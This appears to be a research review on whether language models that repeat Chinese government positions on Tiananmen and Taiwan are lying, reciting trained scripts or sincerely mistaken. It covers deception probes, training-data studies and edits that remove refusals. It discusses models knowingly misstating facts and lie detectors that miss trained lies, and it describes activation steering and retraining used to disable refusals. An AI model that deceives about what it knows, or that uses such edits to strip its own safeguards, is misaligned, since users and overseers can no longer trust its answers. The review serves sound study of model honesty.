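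Training seems to have caused part of the drop. The probe that had held up best, which reads activations after the question "did you lie?", scored 85% on the gender deception when the model was instructed to deceive instead of trained to. Mandated answers are closer to the trained lies, because the pressure to give them is in the weights, so a probe's success on instructed lies is weak evidence of how it would do on mandated answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar gap. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of a smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of a larger one's, though the missed lies were subtle, according to the paper.

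Hollinsworth and colleagues later did better with a larger training set. They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and the Bird Labs model, and their probes reached an AUC of 90% to 99.7% on five of the eight. Trained lying is therefore detectable in at least some cases.

Cooney and colleagues point out that checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can already detect somehow. R1's political answers often don't provide such lies, because its reasoning is usually empty. Cooney and colleagues consider lie detectors plausible as one clue among several in an audit, but think current ones cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. The claim that a chatbot knowingly lies about Xinjiang is one of these.

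### Falsehood or official style

A probe might also respond to how official answers sound rather than to whether they are false. This is a serious possibility in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test because of how they labeled the answers. They told their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade an answer as deceptive if it gave only the government's position as fact, and as truthful if it also reported independent accounts. At the extremes they used, the false answers would mostly have been the ones written in one-sided official prose.

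*Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI deception, ran existing deception probes on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcastic remarks and lines that the model was translating or reciting as an actor. The probes often flagged them as deceptive. A positive result on a mandated answer about Taiwan could therefore mean that the model was reciting a falsehood, as the script account holds, rather than lying.

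von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what probes respond to when a model plays a character with false beliefs. Their 15 characters included a flat-earther and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They took each model's true answers and its false in-character answers and placed both after the same instruction to play the character. With Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of the probe that Cooney and colleagues had designed fell from 90% to 33%, which means that it usually rated the true answers as the lies.

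One cause seems to be that probes fail to separate obedience from truth. The researchers asked models to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared probe scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Eight of the nine earlier probe designs in their results tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful.

Confusing obedience with truth cannot explain Hollinsworth and colleagues' findings. Developers train models to give the official answer, so a probe with this confusion should have rated that answer as honest, but their probes rated it as false. The probes' training data also covered many kinds of falsehood and did not include the political answers, so the probes had no direct opportunity to learn to label official phrasing as false. But von Klinski and colleagues did not test these probes, and they expect researchers have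 yet to find many of the properties that probes confuse with truth.

The existing data contain few true statements in official language, so they cannot rule out that a probe is detecting style rather than falsehood. One such statement is that China's economic growth has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, which a model could write in the style of the *People's Daily*. If a probe scored that sentence as high as a denial of the Tiananmen killings in the same style, it would be detecting the style.

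## Whether the position comes from the training text or from later training

How a model acquired an official position is evidence of whether it holds that position sincerely. If most of the documents in a base model's training data gave the Chinese government's account of a subject, a chatbot that repeats the account resembles a pupil who believes a false textbook. If most of them gave the facts, and the developer later trained the model to say something else, the facts are probably still in the weights and the answer looks more like misreporting.

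Neither inference is certain. A base model can learn what official writers say without believing it. Slocum and colleagues installed false beliefs in models that had already finished their original training. This was easier when the model already found the claim plausible, so the original training text affects what later training can achieve.

### Official text in the training data

Developers rarely publish their training data, but some large collections of web text are open to anyone. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched one of these, CulturaX, for official Chinese writing. They checked its 189 million Chinese documents for long stretches of wording that matched either of two sets of articles: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo,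 an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the official wording.

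To test whether commercial models had learned from such text, Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the official articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. A model that finishes such a phrase has probably seen it in training, though this doesn't show that the phrase affected its answers.

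Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, to test how training text affects answers. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Each version then went through standard post-training in English. Training on 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answers to questions in Chinese more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had smaller effects. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on web pages answered that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted news answered that it was a democracy.

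This is good evidence that text alone can give a model an official position, because nobody trained these models on approved replies. But Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true, so a model could praise China's parliament and still describe the 1989 killings accurately.

If commercial models have absorbed official text in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-language version about half the time.

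The difference was larger in bigger models. A language model used as the judge chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-3.5, and 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and Waight and colleagues replicated their main language comparison on newer models.

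People who write in Chinese may like China's government more than people who write in English, whatever the state does. Waight and colleagues therefore compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Where it was most free, they were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more favourable in English. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain by patriotism alone.

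OpenAI and Anthropic have no legal duty to praise the Chinese government, so these answers show how far text from the web can tilt a model without a mandate. They don't fit the installed-belief account very well, since the same model gives a less favourable answer in English. Either the model's view depends on the language, or it has learned how people who write in Chinese usually describe their government.

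### Chinese and American models on the same questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found large differences between Chinese and American models' answers to questions about Chinese politics. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. If web text alone determined the answers, models trained on similar text should give similar answers in the same language, wherever they were made.

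When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. DeepSeek's remaining answers averaged about 400 characters across all the questions, but about 590 on 30 less sensitive ones. GPT-4o's average was also lower across all the questions than on those 30, but only by about an eighth.

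About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan's rate was only 8%, so it censored mainly by refusing. The inaccurate answers disputed the question, left out the main facts or invented something. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The model very probably didn't absorb that claim from state media, because the claim isn't the official account of him. It may have known little about Liu, perhaps because censors had removed him from much of the Chinese web, and guessed, in which case the error was sincere.

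Pan and Xu then asked the same questions in English. If Chinese-language text were the main cause of the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused far less often. Every model refused less in English, but the change was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. That gap also narrowed on the 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customers could not fully explain it. Pan and Xu concluded that companies were probably restricting answers to comply with the government's rules, but cautioned that their study could not establish the cause.

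Timing gives a little more support. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study that predated August 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect. But it also came out of academic research, which could explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

The comparison between languages is better evidence about refusals than about false answers. Web pages seldom show an assistant declining a question, so one would expect refusals to come from post-training anyway. Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese documents affected English answers too, so asking in English doesn't entirely remove the influence of Chinese text.

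In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek and every other Chinese-made model tested except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied with requests for posts critical of China 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with harmless requests. Missing facts can't explain the drop, because the requests themselves supplied the criticism. A model that sincerely thought the criticism false might also decline, but the size of the drop suggests that developers trained the models to decline.

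The relative influence of training text and later training probably varies by subject. Pan and Xu distinguish events that the government suppresses completely, such as protests, from subjects on which it suppresses only views that differ from its own, such as Taiwan. BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, including Tiananmen, and less often on Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Chinese web contains many official statements about Taiwan but relatively little about 1989. A model could therefore learn the official position on Taiwan from its training text, but a developer would have to train it to avoid discussing Tiananmen.

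### The same sentence in two scripts

Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau write Chinese in Traditional characters, and mainland China uses Simplified ones. A program can convert a sentence from one script to the other without changing the words, so researchers can vary the kind of source the sentence resembles.

Earlier tests of what models say about Taiwan mostly compared languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested 17 models on ten questions in Traditional Chinese and English. It reports that 15 were inconsistent between the two languages, but its published results show this for only 12. The other three received the same verdicts in both. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed eight questions in Chinese and all ten in English.

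DeepSeek's chat model did the reverse, passing five in Chinese and one in English, which the paper suggests may reflect propaganda aimed at foreigners. Another possible explanation is that the Chinese questions were all in Traditional characters, which may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese sources. Its score in Simplified characters might have been much lower. On another benchmark, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified.

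Not all of DeepSeek's opinions follow the official line. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher in Chinese than in English, and higher than three Western models did. But it rated Xi slightly unfavourably on human rights, and rated Taiwan and Japan above the other countries in the survey. Its ratings of Xi on human rights and of Taiwan and Japan look more like the result of English-language text than of a mandate.

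*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested the effect of script directly. Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also wrote the earlier bilingual study. The new study used 22 pairs of opposing statements: 16 about Taiwan's status, three about 1989, and three controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Each model judged every statement in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, with three phrasings of the question.

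For each statement, Ko measured P(yes), the probability that the model answered yes, out of all its yes and no answers. The score for a pair is

d = P(yes to the Taiwanese side) − P(yes to the Chinese government's side),

and Index S is the average of d over the pairs. For 1989, the "Taiwanese side" is the documented record. A model that always affirms the Taiwanese side and rejects the other scores +1, and a model that does the opposite scores −1. Saying yes to everything gives 0, because the subtraction cancels any general tendency to agree.

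Ko tested Bolt, a version of Nemotron 3.5 from the American company NVIDIA, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each also had a modified version, in which other developers had edited the weights to stop the model declining questions, a procedure called refusal removal. These are the Index S scores for the 16 pairs about Taiwan:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
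| Bolt | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt after refusal removal | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen after refusal removal | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Refusal removal hardly changed the script gap, which is the difference between the first two columns. For the sentence "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", the original Bolt's probability of answering yes was 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional and 0.03 in English. All four models scored between +0.92 and +0.99 on the three control pairs in every script, so they were not simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

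Saying that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic is not necessarily a factual error. But Bolt also answered that Taiwan was under the People's Republic's jurisdiction, with a probability of 0.67 in Simplified characters, 0.03 in Traditional and zero in English. If "jurisdiction" means actual control, Bolt's answer in Simplified Chinese is false.

A single sincere belief would not vary with the script, and NVIDIA has no obvious reason to make its model misstate the facts to readers of Simplified Chinese. The fragmentation account, in which the model uses a different set of beliefs for each script, fits better. But the model might instead be judging what a typical writer in that script would accept as true, without having any belief of its own about Taiwan.

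### Where the script gap could come from

To find the source of the gap, Ko examined 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, another open collection of web text. Among those that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5% of the Simplified documents used phrases typical of the Chinese government, such as "Taiwan authorities", compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Phrases that treat Taiwan as a state, such as "president of Taiwan", appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified documents and 11.4% of the Traditional ones. There were also roughly twice as many Simplified documents about Taiwan as Traditional ones.

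A model trained on such text would probably learn to associate Simplified characters with the official position. But more than 80% of the documents used none of these phrases, and FineWeb-2 isn't either company's training data. The finding makes the explanation plausible but doesn't link Bolt's answers to any particular text.

Bolt might instead have learned the position in post-training. NVIDIA's documentation lists post-training data generated by Alibaba's Qwen models and other Chinese models, so a position that Chinese developers trained into their models could have passed into an American one. NVIDIA reports filtering nationalistic material out of the data for the model it built Bolt from, but it doesn't say whether the filters covered Chinese-language text.

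One of Bolt's answers does seem to come from post-training. When asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, Bolt usually replied with a single sentence saying that NVIDIA's researchers had trained it. The sentence was always in Simplified characters, even when the question was in Traditional ones, and Bolt still gave it after refusal removal. Because the sentence names NVIDIA, it probably came from the company's own examples, and it works much as the script account describes.

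Ko also tried to close the gap by editing the model's activations. Ko calculated the average difference between Bolt's activations for Traditional and Simplified versions of a prompt, removed the part that also appeared for other countries, and added the rest back while the model answered. On statements kept aside for testing, the Simplified score moved by no more than 0.03 at any strength that left the model working normally. By contrast, removing a single direction from the activations can eliminate refusals. Ko therefore thinks Bolt learned the position from many passages rather than through one trained behaviour. The evidence is weak, because other edits might have worked.

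Instructions worked much better. Ko gave the refusal-free Qwen four sentences saying, among other things, that Taiwan is a sovereign state and has not been under the People's Republic's jurisdiction since 1949. Its Index S rose to between +0.93 and +0.97, and the script gap almost disappeared. Because the instructions contained the answers to many of the questions, this shows that Qwen follows what it is told, and Ko expects that the opposite instructions would work too. It doesn't show that Qwen's original position was insincere, since Slocum and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama model often gave up true claims when a search result contradicted them.

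### Whose answer counts as correct

Index S requires a reference answer for every pair. Ko bases these answers on the constitution of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) and on the fact that its government runs the island, and acknowledges sharing this position. Some of the statements involve judgements or predictions, such as whether Taiwan could defend itself against an attack. A low score can therefore reflect political disagreement as well as factual error.

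Even people in Taiwan disagree about the right wording. Ko took 14 of the pairs from an earlier study, and five of them call the People's Republic "China". Ko objects that Taiwan's constitution doesn't use the name that way and that this wording takes a side in Taiwanese politics, so Ko rewrote the Taiwan statements to call the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and the other side "the People's Republic of China".

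Every model's score rose in every script, by between 0.10 and 0.33, but the gap between scripts remained. In Simplified characters, the original Bolt's probability of answering yes to "The Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the People's Republic of China" was only 0.23, compared with 0.91 when the sentence used just "Taiwan".

The drop suggests that Bolt was repeating a formula, because a belief about the island should not depend on what a question calls it. But someone who sincerely held the Chinese government's view that the Republic of China ceased to exist in 1949 could also reject the longer sentence, because it treats the Republic of China as still existing. The original Qwen sometimes gave this reason. In 17 of 36 answers to open questions about the Republic of China (Taiwan), it called the state "so-called" or said that it did not exist.

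Automatic scoring can also misclassify answers. The benchmark that supplied many of the questions fails any answer containing certain phrases, unless the answer attributes them to Beijing in one of a list of approved ways. When Ko applied these rules to the models' written answers, 89 of the original Bolt's answers failed, but 64 of those did not assert the Chinese government's position. Some failed for saying that Taiwan is *not* part of the People's Republic, because that statement contains a forbidden phrase. Ko's earlier benchmark used the same rules, so its scores, including R1's zero out of ten, may exaggerate how often models take the official side.

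### Facts under a refusal, and a position that stayed

Removing refusals affected Qwen's answers about 1989 and Taiwan very differently. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and the edited version refused none. Before the edit, in Traditional characters, Qwen was about as likely to say yes to the statement that the army fired on civilians (0.57) as to its denial (0.58). Afterwards it clearly favoured the statement that the army fired. The pair score in the table is P(yes) for that statement minus P(yes) for its denial.

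| Qwen, before → after refusal removal | Traditional | Simplified | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair score on the 1989 shooting | −0.01 → +0.63 | +0.05 → +0.66 | +0.14 → +0.85 |
| P(yes) to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" | 0.92 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.90 → 0.80 |

The edit changes weights without training the model on any new text, so Qwen must already have had the information that the army fired. This is evidence against the idea that training made Qwen believe nobody was shot. It is weaker evidence that Qwen knowingly misstated the facts, because the original Qwen mostly refused to discuss 1989 and did not consistently deny the shooting when it judged the two statements.

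Some of the official account of 1989 also remained after the edit. The edited Qwen called the events a "political turmoil" in its own voice, as the government does, while Bolt used the government's terms only when reporting the government's view. In Simplified characters, the edited Qwen answered yes both to the statement that the movement was peaceful and pro-democracy (0.67) and to the statement that it was a counter-revolutionary riot (0.60).

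On Taiwan, the edit made Qwen's position more consistent. In Traditional characters, the original Qwen tended to affirm both the claim that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic and the claim that it is not (0.92 and 0.68). After the edit, it still affirmed the first claim (0.77) but usually rejected the second (0.28). The edited model therefore came closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard for belief.

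In the full study, the edit made Bolt more likely to say yes to statements on both sides, so a yes from the edited model may not reveal a position that its refusals had hidden. An earlier trial run had seemed to expose such a position, because the edited Bolt answered yes when asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan was part of the People's Republic, although the original had answered no. In the full study, the probability of yes to that question rose only from 0.42 to 0.60, and it stayed below 0.1 on two other phrasings.

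Qwen's position on Taiwan survived the edit, but it could still have come from post-training, because refusal removal targets one behaviour and may leave other effects of post-training in place. The edit did weaken one habit that probably came from post-training. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared near the start of 160 of the original model's 243 written answers and 85 of the edited model's.

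Bolt's answers suggest that web text alone doesn't explain Qwen's answers. Both models affirmed the official claim in Simplified characters, where web text tends to support it. But in English, Bolt almost always rejected the claim, while the edited Qwen affirmed it with a probability of 0.80. If the two models learned from broadly similar English text, the difference probably comes from Alibaba's choice of training text or from its post-training. Qwen's position on Taiwan could then be a sincere belief that Alibaba's training produced, or a stock answer that refusal removal doesn't affect.

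## What models say when the censorship is disabled

Ko's edit stopped Qwen from refusing and got it to describe the 1989 shooting, but the model kept most of its position on Taiwan. Other researchers have made similar edits, which switch off one signal inside a model without teaching it anything. If a model that avoided a question about Tiananmen describes the killings after the edit, something had been keeping it from stating facts it already had. If it gives the official line or nonsense, the case for hidden knowledge is weaker. The model may believe the official line, or the researcher may have switched off the wrong signal. Nonsense usually suggests that the edit damaged the model.

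### Recognising a sensitive question

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes three stages in producing a mandated answer: the model detects a sensitive subject, chooses how to respond, and writes the text. Frank calls the second stage routing and argues that post-training mostly changes routing and leaves the model's knowledge intact. The experiments covered nine small models with published weights. Eight were Chinese, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was the Western comparison.

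To study detection, Frank trained probes on 24 politically sensitive questions and 24 matched harmless ones. The probes separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models, at every layer tested. But probes also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology, and they still scored 100% after Frank randomly shuffled the labels. Qwen3-8B represents each question with 4,096 numbers, which is enough for a probe to fit any division of 48 questions, so the perfect scores alone don't show that the models detect political sensitivity.

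To check whether the probes had only learned to fit their examples, Frank trained them on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. Average accuracy was between 94% and 100% in the eight models tested this way, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each test used only two to eight questions and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. In a range of middle layers chosen in advance, accuracy fell to 79% for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83% for Phi-4-mini.

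The models seem to represent political sensitivity as a general property, but this is weak evidence about whether their answers are sincere. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model that no Chinese regulator tests, scored 99% at its best layer. Truthfulness probes look for signs that a model represents its own answer as false, and a model can recognise that a question is delicate without doing so.

### Removing the political signal

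Frank then calculated the average difference between a model's activations on sensitive and harmless questions, and subtracted it while the model was answering. Three of the four models tested named no wrong events after this edit: GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Frank concludes that once the censorship is gone, such a model "simply answers the question".

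The results support a weaker claim. In the pooled results, the edit raised the number of accurate answers from 15 of 32 to 17 and cut evasive ones from six to four. The models named no wrong events before or after the edit. They also had little censorship to remove, since none of the three had refused more than five of 48 prompts.

Qwen3-8B behaved very differently after the edit. It described the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, the Communist Party's brief invitation to criticism in the 1950s. Frank reports that 72% of its answers were invented. Of 96 answers, 39% named the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date, so the total comes close to 72% only if it includes generic filler. Another 19% were incoherent, and one answer was accurate.

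Frank's explanation is that the signal in Qwen3-8B carries knowledge of the subject as well as the instruction to censor it. The strength of the edit may also have contributed. In Frank's formula, a strength of 1 removes the signal exactly, and higher strengths reverse it. The strengths tested on this model ran from 2 to 20, and Frank reports that its answers became less coherent at the top of that range. Casademunt and colleagues drew accurate accounts of censored subjects from the larger Qwen3-32B, so the Pearl Harbor answers are weak evidence that Qwen3-8B never learned about 1989.

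To check that the effect was specific to the political signal, Frank also tried removing signals for sentiment or formality, or a random signal, which changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. The effect also depended on which questions were used to find the political signal. Removing a signal found with Tiananmen questions eliminated Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject, while removing one found with questions on eight subjects reduced its refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

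The signal also differs between models. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's signal to GLM-4, refusals fell from five of 48 to four. Even within one model, refusal may not depend on a single component. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced refusals in Qwen3-8B to an early component that helps start them and many later ones that strengthen them. The model refused only nine of 120 political prompts, and Tiananmen was the only subject it refused consistently.

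### Recognition without censorship

If recognising a subject and censoring it are separate steps, some models should recognise a subject without censoring it. Frank's example is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes indicated that the model recognised political content, but it refused none of the English questions and only one of 16 in Chinese. Frank concludes that 01.AI never trained it to act on what it detects.

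That conclusion goes too far, because Frank measured only Yi's refusals and excluded it from the main results over problems with the data. Frank argues in the same paper that refusals are a poor measure of censorship. A model that answered every question with the official account would also have refused nothing.

The comparison of answers in Chinese is more informative, since human readers classified them. An answer could fall into more than one category:

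| Model | Probe accuracy on new subjects | Accurate | State narrative | Evasive | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 94% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 95% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The four models recognised sensitive subjects about equally well but answered very differently. A second reader agreed closely on which answers were state narratives, but much less on which were evasive. Each row is based on 32 answers. Half of them apparently came from a model with an unrelated signal removed, so there were probably only 16 different questions.

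GLM-Z1, a sibling of GLM-4 that Zhipu trained to reason, answered all 32 English questions factually, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. Of the 16 Chinese questions, it refused three or four, on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The English answers show that GLM-Z1 has the facts in its weights. The refusals could come from a rule the model applies in Chinese, or from a stock reply that Chinese questions trigger.

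### From refusals to state narratives

Frank asked the nine models the 16 pointed questions in Chinese and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official talking points). On matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings of students at Kent State University in Ohio, every model scored about 1.

On the Chinese subjects, Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) refused one of the 16 questions and averaged 4.33 on the rest. Qwen3-8B (April 2025) refused four and averaged 4.83. Two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none and averaged 5.00. A test that counted only refusals would therefore rate the newest models as the least censored. The shift from refusing to denying also matters for the question of sincerity, because a denial is a claim that can be false.

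China's national standard limits refusals and took effect three months before the Qwen3.5 models came out, so it may have encouraged the change. But no evidence links Alibaba's training to that limit, and Ko's results on 1989 show that models in the family still refuse some questions.

The scores are uncertain. In a related task, Gemini classed 43 of 96 answers as evasive in the Chinese government's favour, and a human reader agreed on only 14 of them. Nobody checked the perfect 5.00 against human judgement. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were also short, formulaic statements that the judge rated as close to refusals.

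Frank is the paper's only author, and the number of questions is small throughout, which can change the results considerably. In a first screening of commercial models with eight questions each, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 points more often than matched Western ones. With 32 questions, the gap was nine points. Baidu's model appeared to censor Western subjects 50 points more often with eight questions, but Chinese subjects 74 points more often with 32.

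### Stronger tests on larger models

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, edited a much larger model, the 80-billion-weight Qwen3-Next. They found how its activations differed between questions it avoided and questions it answered, then pushed them toward the pattern for answered questions. On 340 sensitive prompts about China, the refusal rate fell from 92% to 24%. They counted state narratives, changes of subject and denials of documented events as refusals, so the edit affected much more than explicit refusals to answer.

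The edited model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. In two smaller Qwen models, the same method reduced those refusals to 78 and 55. Apparently, political avoidance and the refusal of harmful requests are separate enough in the large model, but not in the smaller ones, for an edit to remove the avoidance alone.

When asked for specifics about Tiananmen in 1989, the original Qwen3-Next suggested talking about "something more positive". The edited version wrote a long timeline, from the death of the reformist leader Hu Yaobang in April to the arrests in June, and gave both the official death toll and much higher estimates. But the timeline has soldiers firing into crowds by 2 June, a day early, and lists the dissident Chen Ziming among the victims, although he lived until 2014.

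The fall from 92% to 24% shows that the model started to engage with the questions, and the examples show that at least some of its answers were substantially right. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were true, so it is unknown how much of the rest was stored knowledge and how much was plausible invention.

A different signal controls whether a reasoning model reasons before it answers. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts. The models skipped reasoning on 60% to 75% of these prompts, but on no more than about 5% of other prompts, whether harmless or harmful. On at least a third of the sensitive prompts, they skipped reasoning and answered without refusing, often with something close to the Chinese government's position.

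When Cyberey and Evans reversed the signal behind this behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model, it began to reason again. It then gave political suppression and censorship as the reasons Tiananmen was taboo in China. The model would not discuss these things before the edit, which supports the idea that training had cut the answer off before the facts could appear.

### R1 1776 and what remained in it

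Some developers have tried to remove the censorship permanently by retraining the model. The best-known result is R1 1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity released on 18 February 2025. According to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*, the company identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors and collected users' questions about them for further training. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and language models judged how often the model evaded questions or gave sanitised answers.

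Retraining a model gives weaker evidence about the original than editing it does, because new training examples can add facts. R1 1776 could have learned what it says about Tiananmen from Perplexity's training examples. R1's answers to prefilled openings are better evidence that it already had the information.

Outside testing by Rager and colleagues found that some of the old behaviour had survived in R1 1776. At full precision, a 70-billion-weight version of the model gave a factual account of Tiananmen. They also tested a copy with its weights stored as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory that rounds each weight slightly. This copy left its reasoning empty and refused to answer. Perplexity served the 8-bit version to customers for a time.

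Rounding the weights adds no political content, so the refusal must have already been in the retrained model, and small numerical changes were enough to bring it back. Similarly, a light edit can make a censored model state facts it previously withheld. In both cases, later training had changed which answer the model usually gives without erasing the other one. "Uncensored" models from other publishers can also keep traces of their earlier training, such as the official wording on Taiwan that the China Media Project found in one of them.

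### What an edited model can show about the original

An edited model is a different model, so its answers are evidence of what the original had stored, but only indirect evidence of what it believed. The strength of this evidence depends on the question. García-Ferrero and colleagues' edit made the same change for every question, so it could not have supplied the date of Hu Yaobang's death or the events of the hunger strike. Those details must have come from the model's weights.

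Yes-or-no questions are a much poorer test, since an edit that pushes the model in one direction might turn a no into a yes without drawing on any knowledge. Questions of political status have the same weakness. As Cyberey and Evans increased the strength of their edit, the model's answer about Taiwan went from the official One China position to an acknowledgement that the matter was complicated, and then to a statement that Taiwan is an independent nation. These answers are incompatible, so they can't all be what the original model believed, and the researchers could not tell from the answers which strength, if any, produced the honest one.

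Edits can also make a model refuse questions it would otherwise answer. When García-Ferrero and colleagues pushed Qwen3-Next towards refusal, the share of general political questions it refused rose from 25% to as much as 72%. These included questions about the president of the European Commission and Britain's health service. The edited model presumably still had its information about both, and it would be odd to say that its refusals revealed a hidden reluctance in the original.

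Qwen3-8B's edited answers placed the Tiananmen protests at Pearl Harbor, the clearest evidence that such answers don't necessarily reveal what the original model believed. An accurate answer from an edited model is stronger evidence, because chance is unlikely to produce a correct sequence of events, but it still doesn't show what role those facts played before the edit. Frank's three stages include no step at which the model compares its answer with what it has stored, so the edited model could state the facts whether or not the original had represented its denial as false.

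## How the four accounts could be told apart by experiment

Prefilled openings, example answers and edits that disable censorship can all bring out facts that a chatbot leaves out of its ordinary replies. Those results count against a thoroughly installed belief but do little to separate the other three accounts, because a model still has the facts whether it knowingly misstates them, recites a script or believes different things in different contexts. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need tests for which the accounts predict different results, run on the same model and the same claim.

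Take a chatbot that says in Chinese that the army fired on no one in Beijing in June 1989. The accounts predict these results:

| Test | Installed belief | Knowing misstatement | Script | Belief that varies with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral questioning, with nothing pushing towards either answer | Denies the shooting | Reports the shooting | Reports it, if the question no longer triggers the trained reply | Depends on language and format |
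| Judging its own answer, presented as another model's | Calls it true | Calls it false | Usually calls it false, because the script covers answering and not judging | True in Chinese, false in English |
| Using the fact in an unrelated task | Works from the denial | Works from the shooting, unless it is protecting the lie | Works from the shooting | Works from whichever claim it holds in that context |
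| Stability across languages | Same denial everywhere | Answer may change, but its judgement of what is true does not | Answer may change, but judgement does not | Answer and judgement change together |
| Answers after an edit that disables the censorship | Denies the shooting | Reports the shooting | Reports the shooting | Denies it, unless the edit also switches the context |
| Speed of relearning the truth | Slow, like learning something new | Fast | Fast | Fast |

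No row of the table separates knowing misstatement from a script by much. The table also describes models that fit a single account, but a real model could recite a formula about Taiwan and knowingly misstate why Qin Gang lost his post, so each claim needs its own set of tests.

### Running the tests

Researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking neutral questions, as in Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark and the lie-detection competition described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*. The pressure behind a mandated answer is in the model's weights, so it can remain even when the question is neutral, and researchers have to vary the wording to find out what triggers the official reply.

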